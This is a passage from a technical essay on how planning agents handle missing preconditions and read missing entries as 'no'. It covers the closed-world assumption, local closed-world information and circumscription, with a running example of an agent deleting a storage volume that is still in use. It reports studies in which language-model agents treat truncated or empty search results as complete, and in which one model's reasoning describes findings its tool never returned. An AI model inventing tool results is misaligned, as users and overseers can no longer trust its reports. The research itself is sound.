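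Without that addition to the goal, the method offers much less protection. Garland and Lesh use "failure" to mean not reaching the goal, and in their model an action with a false precondition does nothing. The original reset destroyed P's data but reached its goal, so it would not count as a failure.

Most plans have some risks, so the planner can generate several and choose the one with the fewest, perhaps giving some types of risk more weight. In the reset, leaving v7 in place removes at least one risk, because the plan no longer depends on the unlisted preconditions of delete. A plan with fewer risks isn't always better, though, because more of them may turn out to be real.

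Garland and Lesh tested whether counting risks helps on average by generating artificial planning problems and hiding some of the preconditions and effects from the planner. In an experiment on the order of actions, 76.7% of all plans succeeded, compared with 87.6% of the tenth with the fewest risks. In another, on the choice between similar actions, the figures were 74.7% and 85.4%. The count was useful in both experiments even though neither used the designer's statements. But the researchers had built the problems so that most plans would work despite the omissions. When they hid details in existing, highly crafted planning problems, almost no plan worked, so ranking the plans could do little to improve the results.

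*Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (Garland and Lesh, 2002) describes a later version that tracks risks while the agent is working. Each fact carries the risks of the actions that the agent has relied on to establish or preserve it, until an observation clears them. For example, if an agent has carried out a hundred operations since it last checked the mounts of v7, any of them might have changed the mounts without its knowledge, and checking again removes all of those risks. A precondition that nobody has observed, and that no action or known event has established, counts as a separate risk.

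### Counting the models in which a plan fails

Often the designer can name the conditions in doubt. In *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, Weber and Bryce (2011) let an action have possible preconditions and effects as well as known ones. Each possible precondition or effect is either real or not, so n of them give 2ⁿ complete models. Their planner, DeFault, tries to find plans that fail in as few of these models as possible.

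Setting P aside for now, we suppose that delete(v7) may have one or both of two preconditions beyond those in its description: the volume's deletion lock must be off, and a copy of the data must exist elsewhere. This gives four possible models. The lock is currently on and there is no copy, but the planner can add a step to unlock the volume, a step to copy the data, or both. We assume that these steps work.

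| What delete(v7) really requires | Delete at once | Unlock first | Copy first | Unlock and copy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | works | works | works | works |
| Lock off | fails | works | fails | works |
| Copy elsewhere | fails | fails | works | works |
| Both | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Models in which the plan fails | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

DeFault avoids writing out such a table by attaching a logical formula to each action and fact. Each formula describes the models in which the plan will have failed by that point, and DeFault updates the formulas step by step. For the plan that deletes at once, the formula is "the lock matters or the copy matters", which is true in three of the four models.

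Counting models treats them all as equally likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the copy matters and a 10% chance that the lock does. Unlocking first and copying first still tie at two models each, but unlocking first fails 90% of the time and copying first fails 10% of the time. A designer who has even rough probabilities should use them.

The number of models also grows very quickly, and some test problems had up to ten thousand uncertain items. DeFault can instead count the smallest combinations of items that are enough to make a plan fail. Deleting at once has two of these, the lock alone and the copy alone. In the experiments, this method took less computation than counting models and generally gave better plans. Reasoning about the gaps still took a lot of computation, though. The version that counted only single items found the safer plan in 629 cases, compared with 155 for a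 version that ignored the uncertainty, but it solved fewer problems within the time and memory limits (1,075 compared with 1,751).

Weber and Bryce also built an agent, Goalie, that carries out DeFault's plans and learns from the results. If an action changes the state, Goalie infers that it succeeded and rules out any possible precondition that was false at the time. If nothing changes, at least one of those possible preconditions may be real. Goalie tries actions that might fail in order to learn from them.

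That works for the lock, since the storage system rejects the request and the agent loses nothing. It fails badly for the copy, because the agent deletes v7 without one, sees that v7 is gone as expected, and gets no error. The agent wrongly concludes that deletion doesn't require a copy, and will be more confident the next time it deletes something.

An agent can avoid this by asking somebody. Weber (2012), in *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains*, extended Goalie to ask an expert questions chosen from the combinations of uncertain features that would make its current plan fail. Goalie needed fewer questions this way than when it asked indiscriminately, and it succeeded more often than with either indiscriminate questions or trial and error. For the reset, the agent would ask about the lock and the copy, but not about uncertain features of actions outside its plan.

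### Allowing only what has worked before

If nobody can describe the action at all, records of successful use can stand in for a description. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, assume that the agent has complete records of the state before and after each action in a set of successful runs, and that it can't afford a single failure. Their reasoning starts from a simple observation. If an action once succeeded when x was false, then x isn't a precondition. Every real precondition must therefore be among the facts that held every time:

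pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s, taken over all recorded transitions ⟨s, a, s′⟩

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. The records can't show which of these shared facts mattered, so the learner requires all of them.

Suppose a company has records of three successful deletions. Each time, no service had the volume mounted, a copy of the data existed elsewhere, and it was a weekday. Two of the volumes were in Europe and one was in America. The learned precondition drops the location and keeps the other three facts. It blocks delete(v7) on two grounds, that P has the volume mounted and that no copy exists, although nobody wrote down either rule. It also forbids deletions on Sundays until the records include a successful Sunday deletion.

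Effects need more care, because an action may have an effect that never appeared in the recorded cases. Suppose deleting a volume also switches off an alarm, but the alarm was already off in all three cases. The learner can't detect this effect, but it includes "alarm off" in the learned precondition because that was true before every recorded deletion. The model therefore allows a deletion only when the alarm is already off, so the hidden effect changes nothing. This is why Stern and Juba can prove that every plan valid in the learned model will work in reality.

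The price is that the agent may find no plan when a perfectly good one exists. With no records, it can do nothing at all. Stern and Juba work out how many recorded runs are enough:

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values a variable can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will then find a plan for all but a fraction ε of solvable tasks, provided that new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For 4 actions, 20 yes-or-no variables, and ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 3,030 runs. Fewer may be enough, but that many runs would require a lot of resets.

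The volume example also makes the method look more capable than the 2017 version is. I pooled deletions of different volumes, but that version treats delete(v7) and delete(v9) as unrelated actions, and people normally delete a volume only once.

 Stern and Juba leave generalising from one to the other for future work.

The guarantee also depends on what the records contain. If they don't include the location of backups, the learner can't require a backup stored elsewhere. And if somebody once deleted a volume along with its only backups and nobody noticed, the records list that deletion as a success, and the learner drops that requirement.

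Later work, including *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), pairs the cautious model with an optimistic one. The paper calls the cautious model sound, because its plans work, and the optimistic model complete, because it yields a plan whenever a working plan exists, though the plan it yields may fail. The optimistic model can also use records of failures. If an action failed when only one of its suspected preconditions was false, that precondition must be real. When only the optimistic model yields a plan, the conditions on which the two models differ are the ones to look up.

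### Preconditions written by language models

A language model can draft a list of preconditions in seconds, and it was probably trained on more storage documentation than the designer has read, but early results were poor. *Text2World* (2025) reports a test in which a language model checked machine-written planning models for errors such as missing preconditions. It was right 55.0% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and caught 45.0% of the faulty planning models.

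*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes a system in which the language model o3-mini writes a planning model and corrects it after errors. The researchers examined 27 errors from failed trials by hand. Syntax errors were fairly easy to fix because the planner returned a clear message. Most errors that appeared in simulation came from missing or wrong preconditions and effects, such as omitting the requirement that the agent be holding an object before putting it down. Many of these went unnoticed until a later action exposed them. Some were also present in successful trials, so a working plan is weak evidence that its preconditions and effects are correct.

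More recent models do better on an easier task. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models write "contracts" for 100 invented tools, each stating the tool's preconditions, effects and level of risk. They scored the preconditions and effects with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect list. On preconditions, the models averaged 0.77 from a tool's name alone, 0.99 with a schema of inputs and outputs, and 1.00 with documentation. Effects were harder. With documentation, the models scored 0.77 on effects, and only 51% of their contracts were right in every respect.

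The errors mattered when software used the contracts to choose which tool an agent could see next. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the software showed the correct tool in 84.1% of steps. For example, several models had written that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. When Opus 4.8 also had records of the tools in use, its contracts led the software to show the correct tool every time. Agents using these contracts completed 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 99.0% with handwritten contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

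The perfect score on preconditions doesn't mean that a model would have thought of P, because Babu and Iyer gave the system a fixed vocabulary of conditions, and many of the preconditions in their examples are inputs, such as an event identifier, that a schema lists anyway. The tools were simulated, and nearly all the records came from successful runs. The models assigned the right level of risk only about two thirds of the time, so their ratings are a poor basis for deciding which calls need extra care. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that delete, send or share things.

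Even a correct contract must be checked against accurate facts. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that keeps a symbolic record of the state, removes every tool whose precondition is false in that record, and checks each result against the tool's contract before updating the record. If the system makes the closed-world assumption about mounts, delete(v7) passes the first check. The storage system then reports that the volume is gone, as the contract requires, so the result passes the second check too.

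## When missing information may be read as "no"

A contract for delete(v) can require that no service mounts the volume, but storage systems list only the mounts that exist. The evidence that P does not mount v7 is therefore nearly always a missing entry, and the planner needs a rule for when to take a missing entry to mean that there is no mount.

### Reiter's rule

People read missing entries as "no" all the time. If an airline's database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, a customer concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, turned this habit into a rule of logic. Let DB be a database, and let a ground atom be a simple statement about named things, such as mounts(P, v7). The closed-world assumption adds the negation of every ground atom that DB does not entail:

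closed(DB) = DB ∪ { ¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A }

Ordinary logic doesn't read missing information as "no". In one of Reiter's examples, a database lists which of four teachers teach which students, and only teachers a and b are listed for student B. Under ordinary logic, a query for who does not teach B returns nobody, because a missing entry doesn't prove that a teacher doesn't teach B. If missing entries are read as "no", the query returns c and d.

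In the reset, the database contains only exists(v7) once the agent has detached S. Suppose the company runs three services, S, P and Q. The rule adds ¬mounts(S, v7), ¬mounts(P, v7) and ¬mounts(Q, v7), and the precondition of delete(v7) follows from these. But ¬mounts(P, v7) is false. Reiter acknowledged that the rule assumes complete knowledge of the domain.

The planner can conclude "no service mounts v7" from three separate statements about S, P and Q only if it also assumes that these are the only services. If P mounts v7 but is missing from the planner's list of services, the planner wrongly concludes that no service mounts v7, even though it holds no false statement about P.

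The rule makes the database much smaller. With 50 services and 200 volumes, there are 10,000 possible mounts. If each service mounts four volumes, the database needs 200 entries and can leave out the other 9,800. Reiter also proved that, as long as the rule causes no contradiction, a program can answer queries without generating the missing negations. For example, to find the services that don't mount v7, it looks up those that do and subtracts them from the full list.

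PDDL, the standard language for describing problems to classical planners, has the closed-world assumption built in, so anyone who writes an ordinary PDDL problem makes it, whether or not they thought about it. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that the initial state is a list of the ground atoms that are true, and that all others are false by definition. A planner can therefore store a state as one set of facts and test "P does not mount v7" with a lookup. If 20 possible mounts were unknown, there would be 2²⁰ possible initial states, or about a million. An early version of PDDL had an option to turn the assumption off, but Planning.wiki rates planners' support for it as poor or nonexistent.

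### "P or Q mounts v7"

Suppose an engineer notices that something is still writing to v7 after the agent has detached S, and that only P or Q could be responsible. The database now contains

mounts(P, v7) ∨ mounts(Q, v7)

The statement that P or Q mounts volume v7 doesn't entail that P mounts it, so the rule adds ¬mounts(P, v7). It doesn't entail that Q mounts it either, so the rule adds ¬mounts(Q, v7). Together the three statements are contradictory, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the deletion is safe. Reiter gives the same example in abstract form.

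Real software is unlikely to derive the contradiction. A program that looks up one fact at a time would find no entry for P and none for Q, and would report that the volume is free, even though it follows from its records that the volume is in use.

Reiter proved that this can't happen if the database is consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive part. "P mounts v7" is a Horn clause, and so is "if P mounts a volume, its replica does too", because that means "P doesn't mount it or the replica does". "P or Q mounts v7" has two positive parts, so it isn't one. The initial state of a simple PDDL problem is a list of plain facts, so it can't produce the contradiction, but it also can't express the engineer's observation. A designer limited to such a list could enter both mounts. One entry might be false, but the planner wouldn't delete the volume until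 somebody had found out which.

Another of Reiter's theorems states that in a consistent Horn database, purely negative statements do not affect the answers that the rule gives. If somebody confirms that Q does not mount v7 and records it, every query returns what it returned before, so a user cannot tell from the answers whether anyone has checked Q.

### The cost of treating everything else as unknown

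Under the open-world assumption, anything not recorded counts as unknown. The planner would then stop at delete(v7), as the 1971 planner would have, but it would also stop in many places where continuing would be harmless. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes two difficulties in building XII, a planner for a software robot, or "softbot", that carried out tasks by sending commands to the Unix operating system.

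One difficulty is handling statements about all objects of a kind. A classical planner turns the goal of write-protecting all the files in a folder called /tex into a separate goal for each file it has on record. Without the closed-world assumption, there may always be another file, so the planner can't tell when it has finished. The precondition "no service mounts v7" raises the same problem. An agent can get a reliable "no" for each of services P, Q and R without having established the precondition, because there may be another service that mounts v7.

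The other difficulty is repetition. Golden and colleagues imagine a softbot looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. It contacts the airline and finds nothing. Unless it knows that the airline lists all its flights, it has to try travel agents too, and it may contact the same one repeatedly because some appear in several directories under several phone numbers. Each enquiry also has preconditions that take work to meet. In a typical file search, a softbot with this problem listed folders 16 times and asked for the name of the current folder 6 times without learning anything new.

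### Complete knowledge of one kind of fact

XII's solution was to record where its knowledge was complete. It kept the facts in one database, M, and statements about completeness in another. Golden and colleagues call these statements local closed-world information, or LCW:

LCW(Φ) means that for every substitution θ of names for the variables in Φ, if Φθ is true in the world, then Φθ is recorded in M.

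LCW(mounts(s, v7)), for example, means that every service that mounts v7 is on record. To find out whether P does, the planner works through three cases:

1. If M contains an entry for mounts(P, v7), the planner uses the recorded value, true or false.
2. If M has no entry but the completeness statements entail LCW(mounts(P, v7)), the answer is false.
3. Otherwise the answer is unknown.

XII gets its completeness statements by running commands such as the Unix command `ls -a`, which lists every file in a folder, including hidden ones. If the command returns paper.tex and proofs.tex for /tex, XII records both files and adds LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), which means that it has a record of every file f in that folder. That single statement replaces an endless list of files that are not there. Golden and colleagues stress that this isn't a closed-world assumption, because the command returns complete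 information. XII can also combine such statements. For example, if it has complete lists of the files in /tex and the files Smith owns, it can work out which files in /tex are Smith's without running another command.

Later actions can create, preserve or destroy this knowledge:

- Deleting every file in /tex creates complete knowledge of the folder's contents, even if the agent had never listed them.
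- Moving a file out of /tex preserves it, because the agent still knows about the files that remain.
- Compressing a file changes its length to an unknown value. The agent still knows which files are in /tex, but it no longer knows all their lengths.
- Moving a new file into /tex has a similar result if the agent doesn't know how long that file is. XII can repair the gap by measuring the one new file.

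The same bookkeeping works for volumes. An agent that has a complete list of v7's mounts and then detaches S still has a complete list. If it then attaches v7 to a new service R, it still knows which services mount the volume, but it must look up R if it also needs to know which of them are production services.

None of this covers changes that other people make. If another team later mounts v7, the completeness statement stays in the database even though it is now false. XII assumed that the world changes more slowly than the agent plans and acts, and the softbot attached expiry times to its beliefs as a partial remedy.

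### What XII saved

Golden and colleagues gave the softbot two sets of tasks that involved finding and moving files, and ran each set with and without LCW.

| Tasks | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tasks, 13 of them solvable | With LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 tasks, 13 of them solvable | Without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 tasks, all solvable | With LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
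| 14 tasks, all solvable | Without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The version without LCW reached the limit of 100 CPU seconds on eight tasks in the larger set and one in the smaller, so the table understates the difference. Keeping the completeness statements up to date added less than 15% to the computation for each plan examined. LCW helped most with the larger set, probably because nine of its tasks were impossible. Without LCW, the softbot kept searching because it could not establish that there was nothing left to find.

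*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni et al., 1997) reports that an inference took about 2 milliseconds on average and an update about 1.2 milliseconds, and that LCW cut the number of actions the softbot executed by a factor of one hundred. The 1994 table showed much smaller reductions, about 13-fold for one set and less than threefold for the other, so the saving evidently depends heavily on the tasks.

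Their method is sound but incomplete. If its information is correct, it never returns a false "no", but it sometimes returns "unknown" when its information implies "no". It made over 99% of the desired inferences. For a deletion, a missed inference is better than a false "no", because it only requires one more check of the mounts, while a false "no" could lead to data loss.

The baseline in the 1994 comparison already treated everything unrecorded as unknown. The table therefore measures wasted work, not how many mistakes LCW would prevent in a planner that assumed a closed world.

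### Exceptions and unseen objects

A single unknown item can invalidate a whole LCW statement. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, by Babaian and Schmolze, gives the example of a robot that knows every fragile item in box B, then moves a cup into the box without knowing whether the cup is fragile. The robot no longer knows every fragile item in B, so it has to discard the LCW statement. It then also loses the knowledge that other things are not fragile items in that box.

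Their alternative, which they first presented in *PSIPLAN* (2000), stores general negative statements together with their exceptions. The robot can record that no box contains fragile goods except possibly the one marked FragileStuff. When somebody brings in Box10, whose contents nobody has described, the robot adds Box10 to the exceptions:

[¬Box(c) ∨ ¬In(g, c) ∨ ¬Fragile(g), except c = FragileStuff, c = Box10]

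The agent can still safely lift Box5, because Box5 isn't an exception and so contains no fragile goods. It never needs a list of all the boxes or their contents. For the reset, the equivalent would be "no service mounts v7, except possibly services in the billing account". An agent with that record knows that it can't delete the volume yet and that it should check the billing account.

A simple PDDL problem names every object at the start, but robots keep meeting objects that weren't listed, so they need something like a local closed-world assumption. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas (2000), in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, consider a drone that keeps encountering new vehicles as it flies over a region. The drone can't assume it knows all the vehicles in the region, but it may be able to assume it knows all those in the camera's field of view.

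In a worked example from Doherty and colleagues, the drone has photographed one area and assumes that it has seen every moving vehicle there except possibly grey ones. Asked about a blue car that was moving there, the system answers that the drone has seen it. The answer is unknown for a grey car, for a green car that may have been parked, and for a yellow car that was somewhere else. Doherty and colleagues get these answers with circumscription, a method that makes chosen relations true of as few things as possible and can also minimise abnormality. Completeness statements like the drone's assumption can include some uses of "or" and "not", and the procedure finds every answer that follows, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the database. But the procedure works on a fixed situation, and they had not yet worked out how the drone should update its completeness statements as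 it flies.

Other planners have the agent gather missing facts. The planner in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning* (Off and Zhang, 2011) drops the closed-world assumption and determines which unknown facts are relevant to its task. The agent can then look for those facts, which may make further planning possible. *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* (De Giacomo and Levesque) shows that a simple procedure that is correct only for a closed world can still be used in an open one if sensing supplies the information at the right time. In the reset, the agent could request the full list of mounts just before delete(v7) and then use an ordinary lookup.

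### Three questions about a missing entry

The conditions that XII tracked suggest a test that needs no formal logic. Before reading a missing entry as "no", the agent or its designer should ask whether the source lists every instance, whether it covers everything the action could affect, and whether anything could have been added since. The table applies the test to several places where an agent might look for P among the mounts of v7.

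| Source | Lists every instance? | Covers every account? | Could a mount have been added since? | If P is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount list fetched just now with staging credentials | Yes, for one account | No | Hardly | Unknown |
| First page of a longer list for all accounts | No | Yes | Hardly | Unknown |
| Search of the company's documentation | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Full list for all accounts, fetched last week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
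| Full list for all accounts, fetched just now | Yes | Yes | Hardly | P does not mount v7 |

The test applies only to missing entries. If P appears on the first page of the list, the agent can stop there, because even an incomplete source can prove that somebody is using the volume. The agent needs a complete source only to conclude that nobody is using it.

For the same reason, the test covers only additions. If a service has unmounted v7 since the agent fetched the list, the agent may wait unnecessarily, but it won't delete anything in use. Removals matter for preconditions that require something to exist, such as a backup stored elsewhere.

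Grigorev's missing Terraform state file fails the test at the first question, because there was no list at all.

### How language-model agents read short and empty results

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace with a calendar, an inbox and three other databases. Most of the search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions state this. In one failure the paper describes, a model received five calendar events, assumed there were no others, and answered from an incomplete list. It should have narrowed the search and tried again.

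Styles and Miller report that such errors have become rarer since 2024 but that frontier models still occasionally make them. They don't give a rate, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks, so truncated lists can have caused it to fail at most about 2% of them. The simulated inbox holds only 500 emails, though, and Styles and Miller warn that real ones hold thousands, so an agent working in a real inbox will run into the limit more often.

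Software can easily detect this error. When a tool that returns at most five results returns exactly five, there may be more. If it returns four, the list is complete for that query.

The benchmark's own answer key had a similar fault. In a task about the person with the fewest overdue tasks, the calculation included only people who had at least one, so someone with none could never be the correct answer. Styles and Miller have since corrected it. They also found that agents couldn't identify the person with the fewest tasks overall, because the search returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff. They raised the limit for that search to 200. Before that change, telling agents to be careful would not have helped, because they could not get the information from their tools.

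Many search tools have the opposite fault and return a full page even when there is nothing to find. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied this with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For 557 questions, they removed every passage that contained the answer, then tested how agents reacted to different responses from the search tool. The correct answer was "unknown".

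Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 15.6% of the questions in one set when the ordinary tool returned five irrelevant passages. The figure rose to 25.3% when the tool returned an empty list, and to 34.2% when it returned a message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information. It reached 69.6% when the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". In the other set, the corresponding figures were 40.7%, 71.7%, 80.3% and 91.7%. The wording matters, and an empty list on its own is a weak signal to this model.

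Stronger models weren't more cautious. Even with the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered "unknown" to only 3.2% of the questions on average. They relied on memory instead and were right about 39% of the time. Guessing from memory is reasonable for Wikipedia trivia, but a model's memory can't include which services mount v7 this afternoon. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, almost never gave up, and its reasoning often described findings that the tool had never returned.

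This experiment tested whether agents invent an answer when a search fails, which isn't quite the same as testing whether they conclude that something doesn't exist. Chandradevan and colleagues cite Singh on the second question, who reports that agents treat an empty response as data.

Agents can also search for too long, as the softbot did. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), seven agents had to answer questions with search tools that had stopped being useful. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of the questions. XII skipped a search when it already had complete information. A broken tool never provides that, so an agent needs a separate rule for giving up on a source and leaving the fact marked as unknown.

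### Returning "unknown" from the tool

A tool could make this easier by returning its coverage along with its results, for example "one mount in the staging account; this list is complete for that account; two other accounts not searched". Text searches can't do this reliably, because the software has to predict whether it has missed something. Chandradevan and colleagues tested a lightweight detector, set to refuse at most 5% of answerable questions. It caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. Coverage is much easier to report when listing mounts, because the storage system can determine whether there is another page and which accounts the credentials cover.

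Adding a warning to the results probably isn't enough. When the search tool put a low-confidence warning above the usual irrelevant passages, Haiku 4.5 answered "unknown" for 17.5% of the questions in the first set, barely more than without the warning. For a deletion, it would be safer to have the software that executes delete(v7) make the decision instead of the model. The software can run XII's three-way lookup and block the deletion when the answer is "unknown", just as it would if P were on the list.

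## When to presume that nothing unusual is in the way

Suppose the agent has just fetched the full list of mounts for all accounts, and no service has v7 mounted. Deleting v7 could still fail or do damage because of a lock, expired credentials or the backups on v7, and nobody can give the agent a complete list of what might go wrong.

The computer scientist John McCarthy named this difficulty the qualification problem, and he explains it in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Adding enough such conditions makes the rule for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of more.

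Even someone who has thought of every condition can't make certain by checking that they all hold. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) repeats McCarthy's example of a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tail pipe. A driver who inspects the pipe can't be sure that nobody blocks it while she walks to the front door.

McCarthy leaves the exceptions open by stating that a boat will get people across a river unless something prevents it. That rule is nearly a tautology on its own, so the planner also needs a way to conclude that nothing prevents the crossing. McCarthy devised circumscription for that purpose.

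### Assuming as little abnormality as possible

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a draft of his 1986 paper of the same name, expresses open exceptions with a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". Let safe(v) mean that deleting v harms nothing else. The rule for the reset is then

¬ab(v) → safe(v)

or "deleting v harms nothing else unless v is abnormal". A model, in the logician's sense, is a complete description of a situation that agrees with everything known. There are four combinations of ab(v7) and safe(v7), and the rule excludes one of them.

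| ab(v7) | safe(v7) | With the rule alone | After learning that v7 holds its own backups, and that this is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | possible, and kept | impossible |
| false | false | impossible | impossible |
| true | true | possible, but dropped | possible, and kept |
| true | false | possible, but dropped | possible, and kept |

Ordinary logic accepts a conclusion only if it is true in every possible model, so the agent could conclude nothing about safety from the rule alone. Circumscription first discards models that contain more abnormality than the facts require. One model is smaller than another if everything abnormal in the first is also abnormal in the second, but not vice versa, and circumscription keeps only the models for which no smaller model exists. With the rule alone, only the first row remains, so the agent concludes that deleting v7 is safe.

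Now add two facts:

holds_own_backups(v) → ab(v)

holds_own_backups(v7)

Now ab(v7) is true in every possible model. Two models remain, and neither is smaller than the other. Since safe(v7) is true in one and false in the other, the agent has to withdraw its conclusion. Logicians call reasoning "non-monotonic" when a new fact can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

The method assumes by default that v7 is normal. Because it keeps abnormality to a minimum, it treats v7 as abnormal only when the facts require it.

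The agent has lost its reason for thinking the deletion harmless, but it hasn't learned that the deletion is harmful. McCarthy treats ostriches the same way. Classifying an ostrich as an abnormal bird stops the reasoner from inferring that it flies, but the reasoner needs a second rule to infer that it doesn't. Here the second rule would be that deleting a volume destroys any backups on it.

If A(ab, safe) stands for all the known facts, the whole procedure fits into one formula:

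A(ab, safe) ∧ ∀ab′, safe′ [ A(ab′, safe′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x (ab(x) ↔ ab′(x)) ]

The formula requires that ab and safe fit the facts, and that no other choice of the two that fits makes fewer things abnormal. It varies safe along with ab when comparing models because, if safe stayed fixed, no model with fewer abnormal things would rule out the last row of the table, and the agent would again conclude nothing.

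McCarthy compares this to a minimisation problem in calculus, in which some quantities vary and others are fixed parameters. A designer can use the choice of what varies to separate exceptions that an agent may presume absent from those it must look up. Suppose the agent doesn't know where the backups of another volume, v9, are. If holds_own_backups may vary, minimising abnormality also leads the agent to conclude that v9 doesn't hold its own backups, since holding them would be one more abnormality. McCarthy ran into the same effect when some of his axioms implied that there were no ostriches unless somebody mentioned one. If the designer fixes holds_own_backups instead, minimisation doesn't rule out models in which v9 holds its own backups, and the agent can't conclude that deleting v9 is safe until it finds out whether v9 holds them.

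Everything is abnormal in some way, so McCarthy applies ab to one aspect of a thing at a time. A volume with an odd name is abnormal in its name, but that shouldn't cancel the presumption about its backups. An exception for one thing also doesn't spread to others. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2005), Chilly and Tweety are different birds and Chilly can't fly. Minimising abnormality makes Chilly the only abnormal bird, so we still presume that Tweety flies.

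Circumscription also handles "or", which led to a contradiction under the closed-world assumption. If all we know about blocks is that A or B is a block, we can conclude that one of them is the only block, but not which one. Similarly, if either v7 or v9 holds its own backups, the agent can conclude that one of them is safe to delete, but it can't tell which.

None of this was practical software at first. McCarthy knew of no reasoning program that used circumscription in 1984. He needed 21 steps with an interactive theorem prover to show that the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't ostriches, and he had to supply the key substitutions himself.

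### The same rule as a default

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which appeared in a journal the following year, put defaults into special rules of inference instead of comparing models. The rule for volumes becomes

volume(v) : ¬ab(v) / ¬ab(v)

In *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, volume(v) is the rule's prerequisite, and ¬ab(v) is both its justification and its consequent. If v is a volume, and its being normal is consistent with everything the agent believes, the agent may conclude that v is normal. With ¬ab(v) → safe(v), the agent can again conclude that v7 is safe to delete. Once the agent learns that v7 holds its own backups, ab(v7) follows, the justification fails, and the rule no longer applies. Reiter treats such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

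The two methods don't always give the same results. McCarthy notes that many systems apply defaults to one object at a time. They may conclude of each block that it isn't on block A, but they can't conclude that no block is on A. Circumscription allows that conclusion. Similarly, finding that each known service doesn't mount v7 doesn't establish that no service mounts it.

Defaults can also conflict. In Reiter's well-known example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Circumscription yields only that Nixon is abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican. Default logic yields two "extensions", or sets of beliefs that the rules support, and he is a pacifist in one but not in the other. For v7, the conflict might be between "staging volumes are normally disposable" and "volumes with recent writes are normally in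 use". A cautious reasoner believes only what is in every extension, so it would not decide whether v7 is disposable. A program that used the first extension it found might delete the volume.

### The gun that unloads itself

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott complained that researchers had studied the technical properties of these logics in detail but had mostly not tried them on practical problems to see whether the expected results came out. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, and at greater length in *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), supplied a test that became famous as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a living target. There are four axioms:

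1. The target is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting with a loaded gun kills the target, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the target's being alive.
4. A fact that is true before an action is true after it, unless the action is abnormal with respect to that fact.

The fourth is the persistence assumption, written with ab:

t(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → t(f, result(e, s))

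Here t(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and e is the action. Anyone would predict that the target dies, but minimising abnormality also allows another sequence of events.

| | Expected story | Other story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Target alive, gun loaded | Target alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Target alive, gun loaded | Target alive, gun no longer loaded |
| After shooting | Target dead | Target alive |
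| What is abnormal | The shot, for "alive" | The wait, for "loaded" |

In the second story the gun unloads itself during the wait. That is an abnormality, but it avoids another one, because firing an empty gun does nothing unusual to the target. Each story has exactly one abnormality, which the other lacks, so both are minimal models. We can therefore conclude only that either the gun unloaded itself or the target died.

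An agent would meet the same problem if it marked v7 for deletion, waited, and then started a clean-up job that deletes marked volumes. It couldn't predict that v7 would disappear, because in one minimal model the mark vanishes during the wait.

### Problems that the agent causes itself

Vladimir Lifschitz found in 1987 that plain minimisation fails for obstacles as well as for persistence. Suppose the agent turns on a deletion lock for v7 and then tries to delete the volume. Each action works unless something is abnormal, and a lock makes a volume abnormal with respect to deletion. The agent should predict that the lock will take effect and the deletion will fail. But in a second minimal model, also with just one abnormality, the locking command fails for no reason and the deletion succeeds. Minimisation therefore doesn't let the agent conclude that its own lock will block the deletion.

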